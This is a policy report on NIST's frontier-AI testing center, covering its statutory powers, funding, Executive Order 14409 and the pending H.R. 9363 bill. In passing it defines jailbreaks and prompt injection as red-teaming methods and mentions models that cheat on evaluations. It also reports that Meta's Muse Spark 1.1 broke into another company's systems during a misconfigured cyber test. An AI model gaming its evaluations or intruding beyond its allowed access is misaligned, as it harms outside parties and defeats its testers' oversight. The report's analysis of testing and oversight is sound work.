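# What a standards-agency mandate makes possible and rules out for government testing of frontier AI models

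## NIST, its AI testing center and how frontier models are tested now

The United States government tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models through a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. NIST is a measurement agency that publishes its results and recommends good practice, but hardly anyone outside the federal government is legally required to follow its recommendations. Companies that let the center test their models do so voluntarily.

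Congress founded the agency in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to standardize the country's weights and measures. At the time, American manufacturers were sending their scientific instruments to Europe for calibration. When much of downtown Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews from other cities could not connect their hoses to the city's hydrants because the threads were different. The Bureau helped develop a common coupling, but many cities kept their own for decades because nobody could make them switch.

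NIST took its present name in 1988. Most of its technical staff are physicists, chemists, engineers and computer scientists. The agency runs atomic clocks that keep official US time. It also sells jars of peanut butter whose composition it has measured precisely, so that food laboratories can check their instruments against the listed values.

### Standards, guidelines, tests and rules

A standard is an agreed specification, such as a hose thread that fits every hydrant. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or other rule requires people to follow it. In the United States, companies and professional bodies write most standards, and NIST's scientists take part as experts. A NIST report on AI standards calls this the country's "private sector-led approach".

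A guideline is looser and gives advice on how to do something well. The center's staff write many guidelines. In early 2026 they asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on how to run automatically scored tests of language models. They hope other testers will adopt it voluntarily.

An evaluation is a test, and a regulation is a binding rule with a penalty behind it. Car safety involves both. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes safety standards. The crash test is an evaluation, and the requirement that new cars have seat belts is a regulation. (The highway agency's binding rules are also called "standards", but carmakers must follow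 them, whereas cities could ignore the hose coupling standard.) NIST can run the equivalent of crash tests for AI, but Congress has not given any federal agency the power to set binding safety rules for it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model can lose the label as more capable ones are built. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

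### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the testing center in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, around the time President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30. Congress then allowed up to $10 million to establish it, FedScoop reported, in a year when it cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%. In November 2024 the institute became chair of a new interagency group on testing AI for national security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

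President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The new name fits a wider change of emphasis. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into models, towards security against threats such as cyberattack. The administration's AI Action Plan still gave the Center seventeen assignments, so on paper it was not demoted.

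The center's third name follows President Trump's term for AI. At the end of September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" and also backed self-regulation by the industry, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Federal agencies adopted the term, although some experts said in Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) that it was more aspirational than accurate. By mid-October the NSA was announcing joint guidance on AI incidents with the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", or CAISSI. In NIST's newer documents, "SI" means AI.

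### What the Center does

Its official role is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. NIST sets out six tasks on the Center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
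- make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an outsider can trigger;
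- coordinate test methods and evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international standards.

The second task is the most important, and it is narrowly worded. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that declines to sign has broken no rule. The evaluations are unclassified, so any classified testing is left to others. In choosing what to test, the Center "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

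NIST does not define "demonstrable." It most naturally means a risk that a test can show now, such as a model's ability to write a working attack on a piece of software. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarizes it, sorts the dangers of frontier models into misuse by people, malfunction (including loss of human control) and systemic effects such as mass unemployment. All of NIST's examples are misuse. NIST introduces them with "such as," which leaves room for other risks, and researchers at its AI testing center have written about models that cheat on evaluations, which looks more like malfunction. But a tester with little money will probably spend most of it on the risks NIST names.

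The last task is a strange one for a testing office because it makes the people who look for faults in American models also responsible for defending those models against foreign regulators. The two jobs don't have to conflict, since a reputation for honest testing also helps exports, but they could if a leading American company got a bad result.

Testing an American company's unreleased model begins with getting access to it. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025, says leading companies come to the Center voluntarily for help in evaluating their most capable models before release (pre-deployment evaluation). In cybersecurity, the Center's staff test whether a model can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, sometimes automatically and sometimes with a person working alongside. In biology, they test how well it predicts and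 designs biological molecules. They also attack the system themselves ("red-teaming"). They may try to write prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards (a jailbreak), or hide instructions in a document or web page to see whether the model follows them (a prompt injection).

A different kind of test measures "uplift", or how much more people can do with the model than without it. For risks such as biological weapons, uplift is more relevant than an exam score, because a model can score well on an exam and still be of little use to somebody in a laboratory. The methods are unsettled. The Center issued NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft on November 24, with comments due in February 2027. The Center also draws on outside help. Scale AI produced a test called DualChem to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's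 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The Center can test some models without anyone's consent. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. NIST's list of the Center's output includes assessments of DeepSeek's models and of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. To test an unreleased American model, the Center needs the developer's consent, because the developer has the only copy.

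### Money and staff

The Center gets a tiny share of NIST's budget, about 0.5%. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law: $1.85 billion for NIST, of which "no less than" $55 million goes to AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to the Center. Congress thus set a minimum for NIST's general AI work but only a maximum for the Center, and that maximum is the same as in 2024.

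Published figures for the Center's budget differ because they count different funds. The Associated Press gave $10 million a year, the amount that comes from Congress. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put this year's total at about $15 million, which also includes half of a $10 million loan that the Center is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to upgrade their technology.

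This money probably comes from an award the fund made two years earlier. The fund put $10 million into the AI Safety Institute in July 2024, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), a press release from the government's purchasing agency. The release calls the award an "investment", while a member of Congress who welcomed it called it a one-time grant. The amounts match, but neither the release nor Transformer's article connects them. Either way, the money is temporary, and the Center's steady budget without it is $10 million.

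The same difference affects comparisons with Britain. The Associated Press reported that the Center's budget was about one-eighth that of the UK's AI Security Institute, while Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the Center's funding. The accounts roughly agree on British spending, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, but they differ on whether to count the fund money as part of the Center's budget.

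NIST gives no headcount on the Center's page, but Transformer reported that the British institute has more than three times as many people. The Center has offices in San Francisco and Washington and recruits software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and measurement specialists. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer reported that the Center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so it is limited more by its size than by its staff's skill.

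No statute set out the Center's tasks when Transformer wrote in July. A House committee had advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte in late June 2026 that would put the Center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that the bill authorized $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A broader draft had $100 million. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money separately.

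### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. Trump responded with Executive Order 14409 of June 2, which set up a second kind of government testing alongside the Center's. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models.

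Trump gave three officials sixty days, until August 1, to build the system. They were the treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

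The officials' first job was to develop a classified process for testing how capable a model is at cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn how its model did.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST is not included, even as an adviser. Read strictly, the order has the NSA director determine only where the threshold lies, and does not specify who applies it to a given model. Commentators have taken the NSA to do both. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a company cannot opt out of the label, or see or contest the test behind it (quoted in Breaking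 Defense, 2026). The company's choice comes later, when the government asks for access and the company decides whether to grant it.

The voluntary framework, the officials' other job, deals with that access. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, though news reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. If a company planned to give a model to some banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could get access as early as September 1. The order sets no minimum period, and it requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

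Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause restricts the government less than it seems to. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none. The clause also leaves in place the government's powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's models ten days later.

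Outsiders know little about how the system works in practice. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the framework was complete by the deadline. The next day, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Congressional Research Service had already noted that, under the order, major developers might decline to take part, the review might be too short to find the risks, and it is unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

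That last gap may leave NIST a larger role than its place in the order suggests. Transformer reported in July that the Center would have a "crucial" part in the White House's work on voluntary standards for models, and the NSA sits on the testing group that the Center chairs. The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't replace the Center's tests in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, the government now has two tests of the same models, and the NSA's test determines which models count as covered.

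### The question

This work could have gone to an agency other than NIST. According to Transformer, members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the Center to a separate office in the Commerce Department, or to the Energy, War or State departments. This report therefore examines what placing the Center in a standards agency makes possible for testing frontier models, and what it rules out.

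The answer depends on cooperation, depth, independence and leverage. Cooperation is whether companies hand over their models, how early they do so, and whether they can stop when they like. Depth is how much the testers can examine, from the product any customer can buy to the weights and the developer's internal records. Independence is whether the testers can reach and publish a finding that the companies, the White House or the intelligence agencies would rather not see. Leverage is any means by which a test result can make a developer act against its wishes.

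A company has less to fear from a tester that cannot punish it, so it may show that tester more, but it can also ignore what the tester finds. This trade-off is hard to judge from the Center alone, which is three years old and has changed its name twice. NIST has a much longer record with other technologies. It has tested face recognition software, chosen encryption standards with the NSA involved, and written cybersecurity advice that other authorities later made compulsory.

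## What the law lets a standards agency do

People usually call NIST a "non-regulatory" agency, but that label covers several powers that a government body can hold separately. Six of them matter for AI testing: measuring something, publishing the findings, recommending a practice, compelling people to hand over information, binding them to a rule, and penalizing anyone who breaks it. The highway safety agency has all six over carmakers. NIST has the first three for almost everything it studies, and it can compel information only after a building fails.

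### Six powers

Most of NIST's powers come from one section of federal law, 15 U.S.C. 272, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024). Congress wrote the first version in 1901 and has kept adding to it, so the list now includes physical constants, fire-resistant building materials and the security of election computers, but not AI. The closest item is the power to develop "methods for testing materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems", and an AI model is a system in any ordinary sense of the word. The director of NIST may also take on activities similar to the listed ones, and another section, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, covers NIST's research on AI. So the Center needs no new law to test a model once a developer has handed it over.

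Section 272 also lets NIST certify measuring apparatus and reference materials, such as its peanut butter. The activities the section lists do not include certifying that a commercial product is safe.

NIST's power to publish is broad but optional. Under section 272, it "may" release data that are important to science, industry or the public and that nobody else provides, but it does not have to publish any test result. The administration therefore did not need to ask Congress before it stopped the Center from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, as Transformer reported. In November, ABC News was still reporting that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

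NIST's power to recommend comes from two items on the list. One covers working with other agencies, states, foreign governments and private organizations on codes and "voluntary consensus standards", and the other covers advising government and industry on technical problems. Section 272 also lets NIST sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. In 2022 Congress added "other transactions", which are looser deals that aren't contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. These provisions are the natural legal basis for the Center's voluntary agreements with AI developers.

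NIST's standards can bind only federal agencies. Under 40 U.S.C. 11331, NIST drafts security standards, but the commerce secretary decides whether to make them compulsory for the government's own computer systems, apart from national security systems. That law gives the secretary no such power over private AI developers.

| Power | Where NIST has it | Over a frontier AI developer? | Main statute |
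|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Almost any technology | Yes, once NIST has access | 15 U.S.C. 272(b)(2), (b)(8), (c)(2) |
| Publish | Optional in general; a duty after building investigations | Yes, but optional | 15 U.S.C. 272(c)(27); 15 U.S.C. 7307 |
| Recommend | Almost any technology | Yes | 15 U.S.C. 272(b)(10), (b)(11) |
| Compel information | Building failures only | No | 15 U.S.C. 7303, 7304 |
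| Bind | Federal agencies' computer systems, through the commerce secretary | No | 40 U.S.C. 11331 |
| Penalize | Nowhere in these statutes; a court can punish defiance in a building investigation | No | 15 U.S.C. 7304(f) |

### The no-regulatory-use clause

Congress added another kind of limit in 2014, when it gave NIST a continuing duty to support voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Earlier that year, NIST had published its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that run such infrastructure. Good advice of this kind depends on companies describing their own weaknesses, and a company has reason to keep quiet if its regulator might find out.

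Congress attached a no-regulatory-use clause. The 2014 version bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that NIST receives for this work "to regulate the activity of any entity".

Suppose an electricity company tells NIST that it cannot update the software in some of its substations without cutting off customers. The state utility commission cannot take that admission from NIST and base an order on it. It also cannot use the admission against a second company with the same equipment, because the protection covers "any entity", including firms that told NIST nothing.

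The clause doesn't change any existing duty to report to a regulator, so a company can't avoid that duty by telling NIST first. If a rule already requires the electricity company to report the weakness to the commission, the company must still report it, and the commission can act on the report.

The protection has other gaps. Regulators can discover the same weakness through their own inspections. NIST can also use what it has heard in writing general guidance, which other authorities can later make binding, as they did with parts of its cybersecurity advice. The no-regulatory-use clause limits what everyone else can do with NIST's information. In the same 2014 amendment, Congress also limited NIST itself, telling it not to require "specific solutions", particular products or particular designs in this work.

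The main difficulty for AI developers is that the clause covers only information given to NIST for voluntary standards on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. It does not protect a company that lends the Center an unreleased model for a biology test. Whether it covers a cyber test is less clear, but measuring whether a model can break into software is arguably a different activity from helping a power company defend itself. For now, a developer worried about regulators probably has to rely on its agreement with the Center and on general protections for trade secrets.

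### Subpoenas after a building falls

NIST has to ask AI companies for access, but Congress can give a standards agency more power than that, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had sent engineers to study the collapse of the World Trade Center, but they had no authority to keep the steel from going to scrap dealers, and they had trouble getting the building plans. Owners, designers and insurers were worried about lawsuits.

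Congress responded with the *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002). When President Bush signed it that October, NIST announced that its new authorities were modeled on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Representative Sherwood Boehlert, the law's lead sponsor, hoped the attack would prove unique, but he argued in Building Design+Construction's *Federal agency gets authority to probe building failures* that the collapse held lessons for many buildings in much more ordinary circumstances.

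The director of NIST can use the Act after a building failure that killed many people or could easily have done so. The director picks a team, which must include at least one NIST employee and some outside experts, and tries to send it within 48 hours. After showing credentials and written notice, the team can enter the property, inspect any related design, construction or maintenance records, and test and remove pieces of the building. NIST's investigation takes priority over those of most other federal agencies, but not over a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, and law enforcement takes the lead if the attorney general suspects a crime.

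If someone refuses to produce documents or testify, NIST's director can sign a subpoena that is valid anywhere in the United States. NIST itself cannot punish anyone who ignores it. The attorney general has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can hold the person in contempt if they defy its order.

Within 90 days of finishing its investigation, the team must publish a report on the likely technical cause, with recommendations for building codes and evacuation. Publishing under section 272, by contrast, is optional. NIST must then promote the recommendations and tell Congress each year how far others have carried them out. It cannot order anyone to adopt them. Congress stated in a separate section that nothing in the Act gives NIST authority "to require the adoption of building standards, codes, or practices".

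Congress applied these powers to NIST's inquiry into the World Trade Center, which had started in August 2002. The investigators studied recovered steel and building records, collected photographs and film, and interviewed survivors. In October 2005 they published their final report on the two towers, with thirty recommendations.

The next step was up to the International Code Council, a private association of building officials that writes the model building code most American states and cities base their own laws on. The code's 2009 edition, which came about eight years after the attack, required an extra stairway in most new buildings taller than 420 feet, excluding apartment blocks. Builders could leave out the stairway if they installed elevators designed for evacuation. The edition also required glowing markings along the escape routes of high-rises, and fireproofing that sticks more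 firmly to steel in tall buildings. States and cities then decided for themselves whether and when to adopt the new edition, and NIST could only try to persuade them, as it had the council.

It is harder to tell how much the power to compel contributed. Survivors gave interviews voluntarily, and members of the public and news organizations supplied many of the photographs. But a subpoena power can work without being used, because a building owner's lawyers have less reason to refuse a request when they know a subpoena may follow. The earlier engineers' trouble in getting plans suggests that goodwill alone was not enough to obtain records that could be used in a lawsuit.

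Congress addressed that fear too. By law, nobody suing for damages can use a NIST investigation report as evidence. Under a 2022 amendment in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a team's investigation also has priority over civil suits, although the team should cooperate with the people suing when it can. And NIST must keep volunteered safety information confidential if it isn't directly related to the failure and releasing it would discourage others from volunteering information. Congress evidently expected NIST to keep receiving voluntary information while holding subpoena power.

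This shows that a standards body can compel access, but not whether NIST could compel AI companies without damaging its other work. A building team arrives after a disaster, for one investigation, and may never deal with the same owner again. The Center wants models before release from a few developers that bring out new ones several times a year, so a fight over one model could make it harder to work with the developer on the next. The Transportation Safety Board provides some evidence that an agency can compel companies and keep their cooperation. It can subpoena the airlines and aircraft makers it deals with repeatedly, and they still lend it their engineers during investigations. The Board doesn't write aviation rules either, but recommends them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which does.

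### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would write the Center into law, gave House members a chance to decide which powers the Center should have. The draft is dated June 16, and Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9363 two days later with one Democrat and three fellow Republicans. The House Science Committee then worked from a June 22 replacement, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Most clauses are the same in the draft and the substitute, but a few of the differences matter.

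The director of the Center would set up a process for voluntary agreements to test AI systems for risks to national or economic security. The substitute restricts these agreements to companies and evaluators outside "foreign adversary" countries. The tests could be classified or unclassified, whereas NIST currently describes the Center as leading only unclassified ones. Classified testing could go deeper by using secret material about real weapons or targets. But the Center would have no subpoena power and no right to inspect records, and developers would have no deadline for handing over a model. They could still refuse to sign, as they can now.

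**Which systems count.** Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Center would publish a definition of the systems it covers. The draft used the term "covered frontier systems" and let the Center settle the definition alone. The substitute uses "covered artificial intelligence systems" and requires the Center to coordinate with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. Both terms differ from the "covered frontier model" of Executive Order 14409, which depends on a secret cyber threshold. The Center's definition would be public and could include risks other than hacking.

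Information that a company gives the Center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the Center could not make it public without the company's consent. No government in the United States could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This limit on regulatory use follows the 2014 clause but is broader in scope, since it would cover every kind of AI risk the Center tests. It is also narrower, since it would protect only the company that supplied the information, while the 2014 clause protects everyone.

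The bill doesn't settle whether a test result is information that a company has "shared with or provided to" the Center. Suppose a developer lends the Center a model, and the Center's staff discover that it can plan a serious attack on a water system. If a court treated that finding as the Center's own work, the Center could publish it and a regulator could act on it, which might make companies less willing to cooperate. If the court treated the finding as part of what the developer had shared, a regulator could not use even an alarming result to support an order to fix the model.

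The June 22 substitute also lacks a safeguard from the draft, which stated, like the 2014 law, that it would not change any duty to report information to a regulator. Courts would probably still enforce existing reporting duties, since nothing in the bill repeals them. But a company that had given the same facts to the Center could argue that its regulator was no longer free to use them.

The director may publish evaluations of American and foreign systems but, as under section 272, is not required to and faces no deadline. The substitute adds that publications should go through the usual internal review for NIST's laboratories, as far as the director finds practicable. This review might protect reports from political editing, or it might create another opportunity to delay them. The substitute omits the draft's instruction that the director publish the standards and best practices the Center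 helps to write.

The most useful new power may be access to White House discussions of AI policy. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on the subject. The director could also send assessments and recommendations straight to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, and to the science office. The Center's findings could then reach people who have powers over companies. Those people would not have to act on the findings, and a president could still hold the real discussion elsewhere.

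The Center could hire up to fifteen technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay each up to the vice president's salary. Its authorized funding would be $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, twice its ceiling for 2026.

**Limits.** The bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority," and the whole section would expire five years after becoming law. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the Center's legal basis would end in December 2031, about three months into the last year for which Congress had authorized money. The section promises confidentiality for information that companies share, but the bill doesn't address what happens to that information after the section expires.

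The bill would write the Center into law but give it limited protection. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The secretary could also choose to study whether to move the Center out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within it. Under the draft, the study would have included recommendations for any "additional authority" the Center should have. The substitute adds "any other change", which could include taking authority away.

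### What has happened to the bill

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. By voice vote, members added work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The last addition could matter a great deal because it would make the pace of automated AI research part of the Center's official work, alongside the weapons and hacking risks NIST already names.

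Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million and another to let the Center hire as many technical experts as its mission needed. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported more money and thought the right figure might be even higher than his colleagues had proposed, but he did not want the amount to endanger the bill. So members from both parties agreed fairly easily on what the Center should do but put off funding it.

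Modern Action, a website that tracks bills, lists the June vote as the latest action on H.R. 9363. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the full House would take up the committee's AI bills before the end of this Congress, according to her office. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so its supporters have to introduce it again. Until Congress passes a bill like H.R. 9363, the Center depends on NIST's general powers, yearly spending laws and the administration's decisions.

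### Limits that come with the job and limits that Congress chose

Some of these limits would be hard to remove without turning NIST into a different kind of agency. Measurements alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. If the Center finds that a model can break into six of ten test networks, somebody has to decide whether six is too many, and that depends on who could use the model, what its benefits are and how much danger the public should bear. NIST's scientists can inform that decision. In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the equivalent decision for cyber capabilities to the director of the NSA.

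The voluntary nature of NIST's standards is also central to its work. Engineers from competing companies help write them partly because each company can argue its case and then decline to follow the result. If NIST could impose the standards, companies would have more reason to send lawyers to the meetings. This is a reason for NIST not to make its standards binding itself, but another authority can still turn them into rules, as the commerce secretary can for federal computers and as city governments do with building codes.

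The other limits are choices that Congress could change by amending a statute, with the Center still inside NIST. Congress gave NIST subpoena power to investigate building failures and required public reports on them. The AI bill includes no subpoena power and would make reports on AI models optional. Congress also set the Center's funding, and the bill would set the number of specially paid experts and the date on which the Center's legal basis ends. Congress could, for example, require developers to give the Center a model before release and require the Center to publish a summary of its results, while leaving every decision about the release to somebody else. The Center could then compel information but would still have no power to regulate.

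The practical argument against such a law is that a developer could hand over its model and volunteer nothing else. The Center's staff might get the model without help from the engineers who know its weak points, and with at most fifteen well-paid experts, they would struggle to find those weak points alone. A no-regulatory-use clause is meant to get companies to talk freely. This approach assumes that fear of regulation is the main thing holding companies back, and that they have some other reason to come to the Center.

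## Why companies give a standards agency access to their models

The usual argument for testing frontier models at NIST is that companies will show more to testers who cannot fine them or block their products, that companies can trust those testers to keep their secrets, and that testers who see more can design better tests. If all of this is true, the government gets better measurements by giving up the power to punish.

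Any of the three could be false while the others are true. For example, a company might give everything it has to testers who have too little time to use it.

### Five agreements

The Center has announced testing agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when the Center was still called the AI Safety Institute. Their agreements, which NIST called memoranda of understanding, gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Center has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). That announcement later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

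The May agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. Developers may also give the Center versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. If a tester asks the public version of a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could provide the instructions. A version without safeguards would probably answer if it could. It would also be dangerous if stolen, so a company that lends one out is taking a real risk.

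Neither announcement includes Meta, Nvidia or Amazon. Without an agreement, the Center can test only what these companies have already released. Meta's absence is the most worrying. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems and made changes there during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. A contractor, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly and left the model connected to the internet.

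### What the companies gain and what they keep

Companies get three main things from the Center. The first is knowledge they cannot legally have. Much of what makes a nuclear weapon work is secret, so a company's staff can't write a good test on it or recognize a dangerously accurate answer. Through the interagency testing group it chairs, the Center can put a company in touch with people at the Energy Department's laboratories and the NSA who have this knowledge. Max Fenkell, who runs government relations at Scale AI, told FedScoop that the government brought its understanding of the risks and its "convening power" to their joint work.

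Companies also get early warning of flaws. If the Center's staff find a way around a model's safeguards two weeks before launch, the developer can fix the flaw before criminals try to exploit it.

The last benefit is better standing with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos and four weeks before Trump issued Executive Order 14409. They may simply have wanted help with the new hacking risk. But they could probably also see that some form of government review was coming, and a company that already cooperates can more easily influence its details.

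In return, companies give up very little control. They choose when to hand over a model, which version to hand over and what else to include, and they can stop participating. A developer could give the Center a finished model ten days before launch, with no internal records, and launch on schedule whatever the testers said. The Center could only complain, and if it complained too strongly, it might lose access to the developer's next model.

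### Does the lack of punishment explain the cooperation?

The five agreements are some evidence for the first premise, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic could have dropped theirs after a change of president but renegotiated them.

It is hard to know how much of this cooperation is due to NIST's lack of regulatory power. No American regulator tests frontier models, so nobody can compare how the same company treats a regulator and the Center. Meta and Nvidia have no more to fear from NIST than OpenAI does, but neither has an announced agreement. Transport safety investigators get help from an airline's engineers even though they can subpoena the airline.

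Giving NIST access is also riskier for a company than NIST's own powers suggest. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A careful company would therefore consider what the department, as well as NIST, might do with a bad test result. The no-regulatory-use clause of 2014 doesn't clearly settle this for AI models.

The NSA and the Defense Department, which companies have more reason to fear than a measurement agency, helped design the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped improve the draft, and the companies that officials briefed on the final version agreed to it, according to Nolan. So AI companies will probably work with parts of the government other than NIST. They can also refuse to take part in this framework, though, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would be as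 open with an agency that could compel them.

### Keeping secrets

A company that shares an unreleased model can lose a lot from a leak. A competitor could learn what the model can do, and someone who stole the weights could run it without paying for the years of research behind it.

The strongest legal protection comes from a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to help federal laboratories do research with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how but cannot pay its partner. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, it must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from the partner. It can also withhold its own results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company produced them.

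Suppose a developer describes its safeguards to the Center under a CRADA, and the Center's staff then find a way around them. The Center must keep the description secret. It may also keep the finding secret, but for no more than five years. The law therefore treats information a company provides differently from information the laboratory discovers, and Representative Obernolte's AI bill leaves that distinction unclear.

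NIST has a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Scale AI. A memorandum of understanding, like those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, doesn't by itself give a company the same protection as a CRADA. A company with only a memorandum would depend on its terms and on general laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information, and federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison.

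These laws mostly protect secrets from competitors and the public, and do much less to stop one government office from sharing them with another. That matters more under the August framework, because officials from several agencies will review each model, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

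Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" in that period, but did not make clear whose employees. Nolan took it to include the company's own staff. If she is right, secrecy would burden developers, which often use new models for their own research and programming before releasing them. It would also somewhat limit this internal use, which most proposals for governing AI have ignored.

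So the second premise looks fairly sound for leaks outside the government, but it is weaker if the company is mainly worried about another part of the government.

### The August framework

In August 2026 the administration kept both the rules of the process and the companies' information secret. Officials showed a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before the August 1 deadline and received their comments, according to Axios. On August 4, White House staff went through the final version with a group that included those three companies, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

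Accounts differ slightly on who saw what. On the morning of the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Three of them may have seen the draft but not the final text.

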